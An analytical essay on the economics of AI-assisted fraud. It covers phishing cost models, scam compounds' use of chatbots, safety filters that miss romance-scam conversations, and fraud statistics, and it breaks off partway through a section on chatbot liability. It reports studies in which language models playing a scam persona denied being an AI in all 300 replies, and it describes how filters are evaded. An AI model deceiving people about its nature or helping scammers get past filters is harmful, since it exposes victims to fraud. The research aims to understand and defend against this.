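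The factor of 50 appears to come from the bottom row of the table, where $338.60 is about 55 times $6.10. Most of that difference comes from speed, because the phisher can send 30 times as many automated emails in an hour, while each one earns less than twice as much as a human-written email. In the other two rows, human experts lose money, so there is no comparable ratio. "Up to 50 times" is accurate for the most favourable case but isn't typical.

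The software also costs money to build. Heiding and colleagues estimate 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120, and conclude that automation becomes more profitable than human experts at around 5,000 targets. With their inputs, the crossover is closer to 6,200. Anyone with a bulk mailing list can reach either number of targets. Language models that write code have probably reduced the development cost since.

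The click rate matters more. The analysis uses the 54% rate found among volunteers who had signed up to receive emails. With the 10.4% rate from Braunschweig and the middle assumption about payments, a phisher would need about 84,000 targets to recover the cost of the software, instead of about 10,000. With the lowest assumption about payments, automated phishing would lose money even at Russian wages.

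Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that they also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, so their profits are probably too high. But the minute of human time they count for each automated email seems too much, since elsewhere they describe the same process as needing none. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the dollar amounts. All three of their click values fall between the $0.50 and $17 thresholds from Braunschweig. Model-written personalisation is the best choice in that range, although cheap labour could change that at the top.

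### What the arithmetic leaves out

A click may be worth less than any of these estimates. A shopper who clicks on an advertisement may want the product, whereas a phishing victim may type in a password that is useless to the thief. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, note that American rules guarantee consumers their money back when someone steals their bank password, and that banks can reverse transfers made with it. A thief with a working password may therefore keep nothing. If a successful attack brings in $136, about one click in 300 has to lead to one before model-written personalisation is more profitable than generic mail.

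In Herley's formula the share of viable people is fixed, but successful scams could reduce it if people learn to recognise them. This is one reason Heiding and colleagues warn that large profits may be short-lived. Czybik and colleagues' experiment in Braunschweig hints at this effect. Their generic password email, modelled on earlier training exercises, had a lower click rate than either of the 2024 exercises. The researchers suggest that staff had become more aware, but also that more of them may have been on holiday or had inactive accounts. Personalised emails did better in the same experiment, so people who are wary of a familiar template may not be as wary of a message about their own work.

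Competition has a similar effect, because cheap conversation is available to every scammer and several may approach the same people. If this reduced the share of viable people from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, a scammer paying $0.20 per conversation would need a t/f of 10 instead of 1, and some screening would be worthwhile again. Scammers who don't notice the change could do very badly. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker who is too optimistic about the number of victims, the gain from each and their own ability to spot them earns almost 7,000 times less than expected. But a victim who has paid one scammer may still pay another. Herley suggests that people who have fallen for a Nigerian scam may be more likely to fall for an offer to recover their money.

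Defenders can also make victims harder to find. Herley proposed flooding scammers with false positives, people who seem promising but will never pay. Software can now play this role. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates a language-model system that posed as victims to real scammers for five months. But wasting a scammer's time does less damage as conversations get cheaper. If each conversation costs the scammer $0.20 instead of $20, defenders need 100 times as many fake victims to do the same financial damage.

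*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a contest between scammers and these fake victims. The scammers began to lose money, on average, only when bots made up between 55% and 60% of their targets. The threshold depends on the simulation's settings, but a share near it would be very hard to reach.

The formula also omits punishment, because Herley assumes that online attackers run a negligible risk of arrest. Even a small risk could matter once conversation is cheap. If each conversation carried a one-in-a-million chance of a penalty that the scammer would pay $1 million to avoid, the expected penalty would be $1, five times the $0.20 cost of the conversation. The t/f required in the first example would rise from 1 to 6. A lawful business makes the same calculation when it multiplies the chance of being held responsible for a chatbot's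 error by the error's cost.

Software, web domains and accounts cost money before the first victim pays. Heiding and colleagues budget for a new $1 domain after every 100 emails, to avoid spam filters. Squire notes that a real marketplace scam would also need a listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money. A large operation can spread most of these costs over many victims, so they are a bigger obstacle for small scammers.

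Moving the money, by contrast, takes more work as the number of victims grows. Criminals who drain bank accounts rely on money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on, often without knowing where it came from. *Phishing and Money Mules*, an earlier paper by Florêncio and Herley, argues that the bottleneck in online fraud is recruiting mules, not stealing passwords, and that a shortage of mules may explain why stolen passwords sell so cheaply. Scams in which victims send the money themselves still require an account to receive it, but they avoid some of this difficulty because banks are less likely to reverse those payments. According to a US Senate investigation cited by Satyam and colleagues, the three largest banks that own the payment service Zelle reimbursed scam victims only 12% of the time in 2023.

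A limit on the accounts available to receive payments can cancel out much of the benefit of cheaper conversation. In the earlier example, the plausible letter finds 50 victims and the absurd one finds 20. If the scammer's accounts can handle only 20 payments, the scammer earns nothing from the other 30 victims. Satyam and colleagues gave their simulated scammer 50 mule accounts and no way to replace those that bots exposed. Reducing the cost of conversation to an eighth raised the average profit per conversation by 37%, because the scammer stayed in conversations longer instead of giving up. But the longer conversations also gave the bots more time to extract account details. The accounts ran out after 543 conversations instead of 758, leaving total profit almost unchanged. A real scammer could recruit more mules, but a language model does not necessarily make mules cheaper.

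## Romance and investment scams: replacing the people who chat with victims

Romance-baiting scams take weeks of conversation, so software that can sustain a conversation could help them more than it helps phishing. People currently do most of this work, many of them in scam compounds, which are guarded sites where large numbers of workers, often trafficked, run online scams. Gressel and colleagues investigated whether language models could replace them. They conducted interviews about how compounds work, ran an experiment in which volunteers chatted with both a person and a model for a week, and tested whether safety filters detect this kind of scam.

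### How a compound divides the work

The researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors. The other 30 had senior or specialised roles, such as compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The sample is unusually large for such a dangerous subject, but it leans towards people who got out and were willing to talk, because the researchers found participants through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts.

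A compound may be purpose-built or converted from a casino or apartment block, and several scam companies can share it. Gressel and colleagues divide these companies' scam into three stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | Mass first messages, then questions to find out who has money and seems receptive | Low-level workers |
| Line | Weeks or months of daily messages that build affection and trust | Low-level workers |
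| Sinker | A fake investment site, small winnings the victim can withdraw, then pressure and invented fees | Senior staff |

In the Hook stage, managers expect workers to learn a target's name, age, job, family background and investment experience within the first few conversations. The team drops people who have little money, rarely reply or keep expressing doubts. Herley's model predicts this screening when conversation takes labour.

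Workers in the Line stage follow scripts, often by copying and pasting. One survivor from Myawaddy, in Myanmar, played a successful woman in her 30s who worked in the beauty industry. The company had chosen that industry because most men wouldn't ask about it in detail.

In the division of about 300 people described earlier, 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and Line stages. The researchers mapped the division using floor plans that survivors sketched and staffing figures that its personnel department confirmed. Their abstract applies the 87% to scam labour in general, although one division is not enough evidence for that. Still, 127 of the 145 insiders described similar handovers between stages, so most companies probably have a large chat staff and a much smaller senior one.

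Handovers between workers should make automation easier. A victim may already talk to several workers in turn under one name, so a company could use software for one stage without reorganising the rest.

### What the workers use ChatGPT for

Thirty-four insiders reported using ChatGPT daily. They routinely asked it to polish rough drafts, for example to make them sound upper-class and professional. They also routinely used it to translate and to write replies to a victim's recent messages, which they pasted in. One worker who spoke no English said, "It is all ChatGPT now," and liked being able to choose the emotional tone of a translation.

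Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government. Thirty of the 34 mentioned using a VPN, software that hides a user's location, to reach ChatGPT.

More ambitious uses were only pilots, each reported by fewer than 12 of the 34 insiders. Some companies had models write varied opening messages, or let one worker use a model to answer several victims at once. None of the insiders described a company that had automated the whole Line stage or an entire scam. In most cases a worker still passed text between the victim and the chatbot, although the chatbot might have written most of it.

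### A week of chatting with a person and a model

To test whether a model could handle the Line stage by itself, Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers to text two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was software built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

Both partners followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversations friendly rather than romantic. They began with small talk and moved to more personal subjects. On the fourth day the software's persona came down with a fever, which gave volunteers a reason to feel sorry for it. Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished, most of them from a university community and its wider network.

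The volunteers then rated how much they trusted each partner. The model scored higher overall (p = 0.007). If people trusted both equally, a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time. The model's lead was clearest on emotional trust and feelings of connection. It also scored higher on reliability and on a separate scale for trust in online conversations, but those differences could have been due to chance.

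On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model persuaded about ten people (46%) and the human partner about four (18%). Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but don't give a p-value for it. Because every volunteer received both requests, a standard exact test uses only those who agreed to one and refused the other. At the usual 5% threshold, the result would be significant only if all four people who agreed to the human partner's request had also agreed to the model's.

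The requests also differed, because the person recommended a puzzle app, while the model recommended a productivity app that its persona claimed to have helped improve and had first mentioned two days earlier. Some people who would ignore a tip about a puzzle app would try a friend's project. Swapping the apps for half the volunteers could have separated the effect of the partner from the effect of the request.

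The biggest limitation is that the human partners were university employees with six hours of training who chatted as part of their jobs. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model, which suggests that it was more available, more engaging or both.

Workers in scam compounds have much more practice and work far longer hours than the human partners in Gressel and colleagues' experiment. *Amid Crackdown, Few Signs of a Slowdown in Scam Compounds* (Scherling, 2026) reports that trafficked workers are on shift for up to 19 hours a day. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers would probably outperform these partners, so the experiment shows a model beating beginners.

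The 46% figure also does not predict how many people would send money. Installing an app costs nothing, and the partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so volunteers had good reason to think the request was safe. The volunteers had also agreed to keep talking for a week, whereas many real targets stop replying after a message or two.

When the researchers revealed that one partner had been software, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because people who had trusted the model reinterpreted its oddities once they knew. That is plausible, but guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so the chats must have contained clues. One volunteer wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." That volunteer had asked the model whether it was using AI and accepted its denial.

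These results are good evidence that a model could keep up a friendship for a week with people who weren't checking whether they were talking to a machine. Current models are much more capable than the one in the experiment. But a real scam can last for months, and a week is too short to show whether a persona would stay consistent that long.

### Why safety filters miss the conversations

Scammers who use commercial models depend on companies that forbid fraud and could try to detect it. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that developers can use to check messages, made by Meta, OpenAI and Google. They couldn't ethically send victims' real conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days of the Hook and Line stages. Three experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the conversations for accuracy.

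The table shows the share of conversations in which each filter flagged at least one message.

| Type of conversation (250 of each) | Meta's Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's Moderation API | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The study reports that the filters detected 0% of the romance-baiting conversations, although its table contains some flags. The researchers read the flagged messages and found that every flag was a mistake. OpenAI's filter, for example, classified an affectionate remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

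Meta's filter did well on tax scams because those messages contain threats and urgent demands. A romance-baiting message that reminds someone to eat lunch looks, on its own, like one a caring partner might send. The fraud becomes visible only over weeks, when the conversation turns to investment advice. By then a senior scammer may have taken over, possibly without using the model. The OpenAI and Google filters mainly look for abusive language, so they missed the other scams too.

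OpenAI's filter flagged 47 of the romance-baiting conversations and only one of the ordinary chats. Even mistaken flags could be useful if they occurred mostly in scam conversations. But each romance-baiting conversation had at least 210 turns, which gave the filter many chances to flag one by mistake, and the ordinary chats may have been shorter.

Gressel and colleagues recommend checking whole conversations for patterns such as sudden intimacy followed by talk of money. That would be harder if a worker pasted in only the latest few messages. A provider can also look for suspicious accounts, and OpenAI identified the Cambodia-based network that Schneier describes.

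Asking the other person whether they are an AI is no better as a safeguard. The researchers had three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, play the experiment's persona and asked each one five versions of that question, 20 times per version. None of the 300 replies revealed that the persona was an AI. All three models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Why compounds still use people

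Insiders said companies had not automated more because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model through an API, the connection that lets software use a model directly. Gressel and colleagues give no figures for either cost.

A rough calculation suggests that the two costs could be close. In Squire's simulated furniture sales, a conversation cost 1.5 cents and a typical successful one took three turns, so each turn cost about half a cent. If a worker sent ten messages to each of 100 people in a shift, a model could do the same work for about $5. Weeks of chat history would raise the cost, since the model has to process some of it before each reply. But Squire's figure covers both sides of the conversation, and a scammer would only need to pay for one.

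Even without giving a trafficked worker a proper wage, the company also has to pay for food, a bed and guards. So people were plausibly cheaper than models in late 2024 or 2025, but the advantage may not have been large. If models keep getting cheaper, it could disappear without any change in the compounds.

The comparison also leaves out two advantages of keeping people. Workers who copy and paste can use ordinary consumer accounts, which gives a company much of the model's writing ability without paying for every message. Captive workers can also bring in money, which a company would lose if it replaced them with software. Companies run up workers' debts with inflated charges, including one for "breathing seaside air", and one insider's family paid $40,000 to get them out of Myanmar.

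Scam companies don't expect to compensate anyone for what a chatbot says, yet they have kept their human staff. Freedom from liability is therefore not enough to make automation worthwhile, because the software also has to cost less than the people. That would happen much sooner at a lawful business that pays normal wages than at a scam compound. This matters for the asymmetry claim, the idea that scammers can use AI freely while liability holds businesses back.

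Cost matters less in the Sinker stage than the risk of mistakes. One error can waste weeks of work, so companies reserve this stage for their most skilled people. They must improvise when a victim resists, and someone also has to run the fake investment site and move the money. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep handling this stage even if software takes over the rest.

In that case, a 300-person division that automated all its scripted chat would still employ about 40 people, who could become a bottleneck. If software delivered twice as many trusting victims, the company would need more senior staff to take their money, or would have to let some victims go. Managers could eventually trust a model with this stage too, since they object to the risk of errors and models are making fewer of them.

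### What compounds have done since

Gressel and colleagues consider full automation inevitable. They expect competitors to copy any company that raises its profits by automating, and they expect police pressure to make large captive workforces harder to keep. But investigations published in 2026 mostly describe companies giving their existing workers more powerful software.

In *Deceptive by Design*, a report for the security nonprofit C4ADS, Di Girolamo (2026) examined two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. One, KT Smart Translation, works inside 14 social media and messaging platforms and translates more than 100 languages. Its GPT-4 chatbot stores what a worker tells it about a profession and suggests replies in character, so a worker with little education could pose as an engineer or a doctor.

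SCRM Champion, one of the tools sold as 007TG, comes closer to replacing the worker. It brings conversations from 15 platforms into one window, writes automatic replies, suggests follow-up messages and lets workers pass targets to each other. But Di Girolamo relied heavily on advertising, job postings and source code, which show what the software could do but not how often workers let it reply without checking its messages. The 007TG business closed in December 2025, blaming hackers.

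Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, who is from southern India, to a compound in Myanmar, where he posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman named Ella. He had four days to make each victim fall in love. In ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, he describes using software built on American AI models to chat with more than 100 people in a typical shift, while supervisors walked among the desks with electric batons.

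Records that Koorimannil smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in one month, or more than 1,600 a day, so most of them can't have received much more than an opening message. One person could not have written to them all individually, but a person still took part in the conversations that followed.

The number of people in compounds doesn't suggest widespread replacement either. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites estimates of at least 300,000 workers from 66 countries. In July 2026 the UN's migration agency, the IOM, warned that the trafficking networks were still growing. Its director general, Amy Pope, said in Global Issues' *Forced online scams* (2026) that victims now came from more than 80 countries.

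These figures make it unlikely that companies have already dismissed most of their chat staff, but they don't settle the question. Better reporting can raise the number of known victims, and a growing industry could hire more people even while software did a larger share of the work.

INTERPOL (2026) warns that AI agents can now plan and carry out an entire fraud campaign by themselves. This may well be true of simpler frauds, but the warning is about what the technology can do, and doesn't show that scam compounds are running romance-baiting this way.

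The pressure that Gressel and colleagues expected now partly exists. Seong Jae Shin, an analyst at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, said in Associated Press' *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026) that raids had destroyed scam centres but stopped none of the operations, which had moved to villas and other properties. A villa holds fewer workers than a compound, so software that lets each worker handle more victims would be more valuable there. But other groups have kept building compounds. Satellite images show at least 25 new ones deep inside Myanmar since a crackdown along the Thai border in late 2025, according to the investigation that ABC News carried.

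Scammers whose personas existed only in text used to struggle with voice and video calls, but AI has made both easier to fake. In Gressel and colleagues' interviews, short video calls with a swapped face were already routine. One worker, on an all-male team posing as soldiers, described a shared laptop that changed the caller's face so the whole team could use one persona. In a different kind of fraud, the engineering company Arup confirmed in 2024 that criminals had used fake voices and images to steal about $25 million from it, after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with people who appeared to be senior colleagues. The technology has also created jobs in scam compounds. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED, describes recruitment advertisements for "AI models", people who make around 100 live video calls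 a day.

### What automation means for the people held

AI has so far brought closer supervision for people inside compounds. KT Smart Translation keeps chat logs that Chinese-speaking overseers can translate and read at any time. A 007TG tool called CloudSeven takes random screenshots and produces reports on workers' behaviour, although Di Girolamo could not establish which AI models, if any, it used for monitoring. SCRM Champion tracks the emotions in victims' replies, which a manager could use to judge whether a worker is winning someone over. Workers have reportedly faced torture for missing quotas, so more precise measurement could lead to more punishment.

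Di Girolamo argues that translation also widens the group of people traffickers can use, because companies can now recruit workers whatever languages they speak. Pope, however, describes recruiters who look for good English and often a degree. Companies may differ, or they may still prefer workers who can check the model's English.

If software replaced the chat workers, fewer people might be trafficked into this work, but those already in the compounds might not be freed. OHCHR found that compounds buy and sell people, sometimes through online marketplaces. A company that no longer needs its workers might therefore sell them. In *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia’s scam complexes* (Ang, 2025), INTERPOL analyst Stephanie Baroud similarly expects criminal groups to use their trafficking networks for other purposes, so trafficking would continue in a different form.

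Ling Li, one of Gressel's co-authors, told Ang that governments may lose interest in scam centres once their own citizens are less likely to end up inside one. Pressure on countries in the region has often followed a prominent case, such as the kidnapping of the Chinese actor Wang Xing in Thailand in January 2025. Police would also have fewer informants, because many of the people who can describe a compound from the inside are workers who got out. Such workers provided almost all the information in Gressel and colleagues' interviews.

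The current response already fails many of these workers. OHCHR reports that scam centres often resume work or move soon after a raid, and quickly replace the workers who were released. This supports what insiders said about cheap labour, since a company that can replace workers so easily has less reason to automate their jobs. Pope said that the authorities identify many survivors as criminals, and survivors often return home in debt, without documents and afraid of prosecution.

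## How much recorded fraud involves AI

Crime figures and surveys depend on what victims notice, so they are most likely to miss AI when it works well. Workers in scam compounds told researchers that they used ChatGPT every day, but the people they were texting had no way of knowing. Most victims also never contact the authorities. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) cites research on romance scams, in which guilt and shame often keep people from reporting.

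### The FBI's first count

The FBI first counted AI-related complaints in its report for 2025, so there is no earlier figure for comparison (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026).

| | All complaints | AI-related | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Reported losses | $20.877 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Average loss | $20,699 | $39,946 | |

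The FBI applies the label to any complaint that mentions AI, so the count of frauds that used AI can be too high or too low. A complaint about a fake trading platform that advertised an "AI trading bot" would count even if people wrote every message, while a complaint about a phishing email written by a model would count only if somebody mentioned AI. The label also covers some crimes that are not fraud, such as harassment and threats of violence.

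The breakdown by crime type suggests that victims miss a lot of AI-written text. The AI label appears on 6% of investment fraud complaints and 2.7% of confidence and romance complaints, but on only 0.5% of business email compromise complaints and 0.4% of phishing complaints. Criminals are unlikely to use AI least in phishing and business email compromise, which consist largely of short written messages. Victims are probably just more likely to notice a fake celebrity video than a model-written email. The share for investment fraud may also be higher because scammers use AI as a sales pitch.

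The FBI similarly concludes from losses that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Investment complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud. The conclusion is probably true, but the gap between these figures doesn't demonstrate it, because the gap would be the same if scammers had used no AI in the other cases.

### Why AI-related complaints have larger losses

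The average AI-related complaint reports a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average of about $21,000. About two thirds of this gap arises because investment fraud makes up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Across all complaints, the average loss is about $118,500 for investment fraud and $13,100 for everything else. If AI-related complaints had these same average losses, their overall average would still be about $33,600.

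Within each crime type, AI-related losses are sometimes larger than usual and sometimes smaller.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | $33,900 | $44,700 |
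| Employment | 691 | $18,200 | $14,700 |

The figure for business email compromise comes from only 135 complaints with combined losses of $30 million. A single theft as large as Arup's, about $25 million, would account for most of those losses. The breakdown also leaves out about 40% of AI-related complaints and 24% of all complaints, but among the complaints it includes, the mix of crimes explains a similar share of the gap, about 70%.

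Age does not explain the rest. People aged 60 and over lose more on average, but they filed 14% of the AI-related complaints, compared with 20% of all complaints.

Most of the remaining gap comes from investment fraud. AI may have persuaded those victims to invest more, or the best-funded scammers may use the most AI. People who lose a great deal may also write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI. The FBI's figures are consistent with all of these explanations.

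### Asking victims directly

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (June 2026) avoids some of these problems by surveying the public. Gallup questioned 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026, and 472 said a scammer had taken money from them or someone in their household during 2025. About 12% of this group said the scam included AI or a deepfake. With a sample this size, the true share could plausibly be between 9% and 15%.

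Even 9% is about four times the FBI's 2.2%, probably mainly because Gallup asked every respondent whether the scam involved AI, whereas the FBI counts only complaints that mention it. Asking directly identifies cases that people would not have thought to mention, but it can also lead them to guess. Gallup notes that respondents judged for themselves whether AI was involved and that it may be hard to detect.

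The two sources also cover different events. Everyone in Gallup's group described a scam that succeeded, while the FBI's million complaints include 191,561 about phishing and spoofing. The average loss in those complaints was only about $1,100, so many of the people who filed them may have lost nothing. Their complaints still count in the total, which lowers the share that involves AI.

Reporting habits also affect the recorded share of fraud that involves AI. Only 13% of the scams in Gallup's survey were reported to federal law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Half the victims lost $500 or less. The reporting rate was 3% for losses under $125 and 20% for losses of $2,000 or more, so scams with larger losses are overrepresented in the FBI's complaints. This should, if anything, raise the share of FBI complaints that mention AI, because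 those complaints tend to involve larger losses.

Gallup estimates that 15.1 million adults lost money to scams in 2025. If 12% of them encountered AI, that would be about 1.8 million people, or 80 times the number of AI-related complaints to the FBI. Gallup's estimate of the total amount lost, $68 billion, is much less certain because a few very large losses strongly affect it. The plausible range is $33 billion to $114 billion.

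The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, has tried to adjust the FBI's figures to account for unreported crime. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarises the group's estimates, which include $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. That matches the FBI's figure of $893 million multiplied by 7.1, the same factor that turns the total losses recorded by the FBI into $148 billion.

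Using one multiplier assumes that victims report AI-related fraud as often as other fraud, and it doesn't account for victims who reported a scam without noticing the AI. The summary also describes the $6.3 billion as an addition to other losses, but the FBI's total already includes the complaints it labels as AI-related.

The reporting rate is uncertain. In Gallup's survey, 7% of scams were reported to federal law enforcement. In another poll, 15% of victims said they had reported to federal law enforcement, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

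### Where "4.5 times more profitable" comes from

In a March 2026 press release, INTERPOL said that AI-enhanced fraud was 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. The release gives no source for the figure, but INTERPOL's full assessment cites Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments for businesses and governments.

*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026), given to a US Senate committee on behalf of Chainalysis, compares scams that had paid Chinese sellers of face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models with scams that had no visible payments to them. Chainalysis could identify these payments because many cryptocurrency transactions are public. Scams with such payments took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the others.

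Those numbers differ by a factor of 4.5, but they are revenues. To compare profits, Chainalysis would have to subtract what each operation spent on staff, software and laundering. INTERPOL may not have introduced the error, since PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* attributes the word "profitable" to Chainalysis's blog post.

The comparison also doesn't separate scams that use AI from scams that don't. Burns Koven acknowledged that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which Chainalysis can't see. A compound whose workers all used standard ChatGPT accounts could easily be in the $719,000 group.

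### Large operations buy more tools

The bigger problem is selection bias. Large, well-organised operations earn more than small ones and are also more likely to buy AI tools, so the buyers would earn more even if the tools did nothing.

As an invented example, suppose 100 large scams take in $5 million each, 900 small ones take in $500,000 each, and AI has no effect on these amounts. If 60% of the large scams and 5% of the small ones pay an AI seller, the buyers average about $3.1 million and the others about $700,000. The buyers average 4.4 times as much only because large scams are more likely to buy AI.

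Causation could run the other way, because a scam that already makes money can afford better software. Chainalysis also has more chances to spot a payment to an AI seller when an operation makes many payments.

Other figures in the same testimony show strong signs of selection bias. By Chainalysis's measure, scams that use phishing kits (ready-made packages of fake websites and other tools) are 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams. Scams that buy social media accounts in bulk are 238 times more effective. Buying accounts can't plausibly multiply a scam's income by 238. Much more likely, serious operations buy accounts in bulk and the comparison group contains many small or failed scams. If so, the 4.5 figure for AI probably has the same problem.

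Burns Koven infers that AI lets scammers handle more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. Scams that paid AI sellers received about nine times as many transfers per day as the others (35.1 against 3.89) and had about nine times the median daily revenue ($4,838 against $518). Dividing revenue by transfers suggests that the typical payment was about the same size in both groups, although this mixes an average with a median. The figures therefore give little support to the idea that AI persuaded victims to send more at a time. The higher number of transfers could mean that AI helped each worker handle more victims, but a larger staff would have the same effect.

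A better test would follow the same scams before and after their first payment to an AI seller, and compare them with scams of similar size that never made one. Payment records are well suited to this because they show dates and amounts. An operation might still buy AI tools while hiring more people, which would make the two effects hard to separate, but the result would be much more informative than the 4.5 figure.

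### A 1,400% rise, and what it measured

Security companies often publish dramatic growth figures, and people who repeat them can turn them into claims about AI. Burns Koven told the Senate that impersonation scams involving cryptocurrency had grown by 1,400% in a year. That figure covered all such scams, whether or not they used AI.

On the day Chainalysis published its research, TechRepublic's *AI-Powered Crypto Scams Drive Record $17B Losses in 2025* (2026) reported a 1,400% increase in "AI-powered impersonation tactics". OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026) attributed both the 1,400% rise and $14 billion in losses to scammers' use of AI tools. It is a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents and does not represent the OECD's official views.

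One of the largest impersonation campaigns of 2025 may have needed no AI. Scammers posing as the American road-toll system E-ZPass sent text messages to millions of people. According to Burns Koven, they used Lighthouse, a Chinese-language phishing kit with hundreds of templates for fake websites.

The percentage also exaggerates the change. A 1,400% rise is a 15-fold increase, but Chainalysis's estimate for all cryptocurrency scams was over $12 billion in each of the past five years and $17 billion in 2025. Impersonation must therefore have been a small category in 2024, and one or two big campaigns can multiply a category that small. The $17 billion is partly a projection, because Chainalysis had identified only $14 billion by January and expected to find more.

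Growth since ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 is also weak evidence of AI's effect because fraud was already growing quickly. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, then to $20.9 billion in 2025. They grew about 2.5-fold in the two years before ChatGPT and roughly doubled in the three years after it. The average annual increase in dollars was slightly larger after 2022, but the totals show no distinct change coinciding with the arrival of language models.

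Police activity is no better as a measure. INTERPOL counted 54% more fraud-related notices and diffusions (alerts that member countries circulate) in 2025 than in 2024. It cites the increase as evidence both of better police cooperation and of the scale of fraud. Both may be true, but the increase doesn't show what AI contributed.

### Losses that involve AI and losses that AI adds

The FBI and Gallup figures are good evidence that AI is involved in a noticeable share of fraud. The FBI's $893 million is a rough minimum for reported American losses involving AI in 2025. It includes some complaints in which AI was only a sales pitch and some in which victims wrongly suspected it, but cases in which victims didn't notice the AI probably far outweigh these.

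Cryptocurrency investment fraud shows how much AI involvement could be missing from the records. The FBI recorded $7.2 billion in losses from this fraud in 2025 and attributes most of these scams to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked workers. If most of those groups use ChatGPT as routinely as the insiders described, several billion dollars of these losses involved AI.

Even the total lost to scams that used AI would not show how much AI added to losses. A scammer who asks ChatGPT to polish a message might have taken the same money with the old script, in which case AI added nothing. Another scammer, who speaks no English, might have reached an American victim only because the model could translate, in which case the whole loss might depend on AI. Both cases would look the same in a complaint to the FBI. To estimate the added losses, researchers would need to know what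 similar scammers earn without AI, and neither complaint records nor victim surveys contain that information.

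## Who answers in law for what an automated agent says

The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* points out that no country's law treats software as a person. Nobody can therefore sue an automated agent, meaning software that talks or acts for someone without a person approving each step. When an agent tells a customer something false, either a person or company is legally responsible or the customer bears the loss.

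A customer who wants compensation usually has to establish both attribution and fault. Attribution means treating the agent's words as those of a person or company. Fault means that this person or company was careless or dishonest. Courts have so far found attribution fairly easy and fault harder, especially in fraud cases, which depend on what somebody knew or intended.

### Air Canada's chatbot

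The best-known ruling on attribution is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. That was false, because the airline didn't give the discount after travel. The answer linked to a page with the correct rule.

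Moffatt bought two full-fare tickets and applied for the refund within a week. An airline representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, this would also have excused it for what its human staff told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's paraphrase, though later accounts often attribute it to Air Canada. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was just part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website.

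That dealt with attribution. Rivers then considered negligent misrepresentation, a false statement made without reasonable care, on which someone relies and loses money.

| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| A duty of care | Air Canada owed one because it was selling a service to a consumer |
| A false or misleading statement | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own policy page |
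| A lack of reasonable care | The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Reasonable reliance | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was less accurate than another |
| A resulting loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare |

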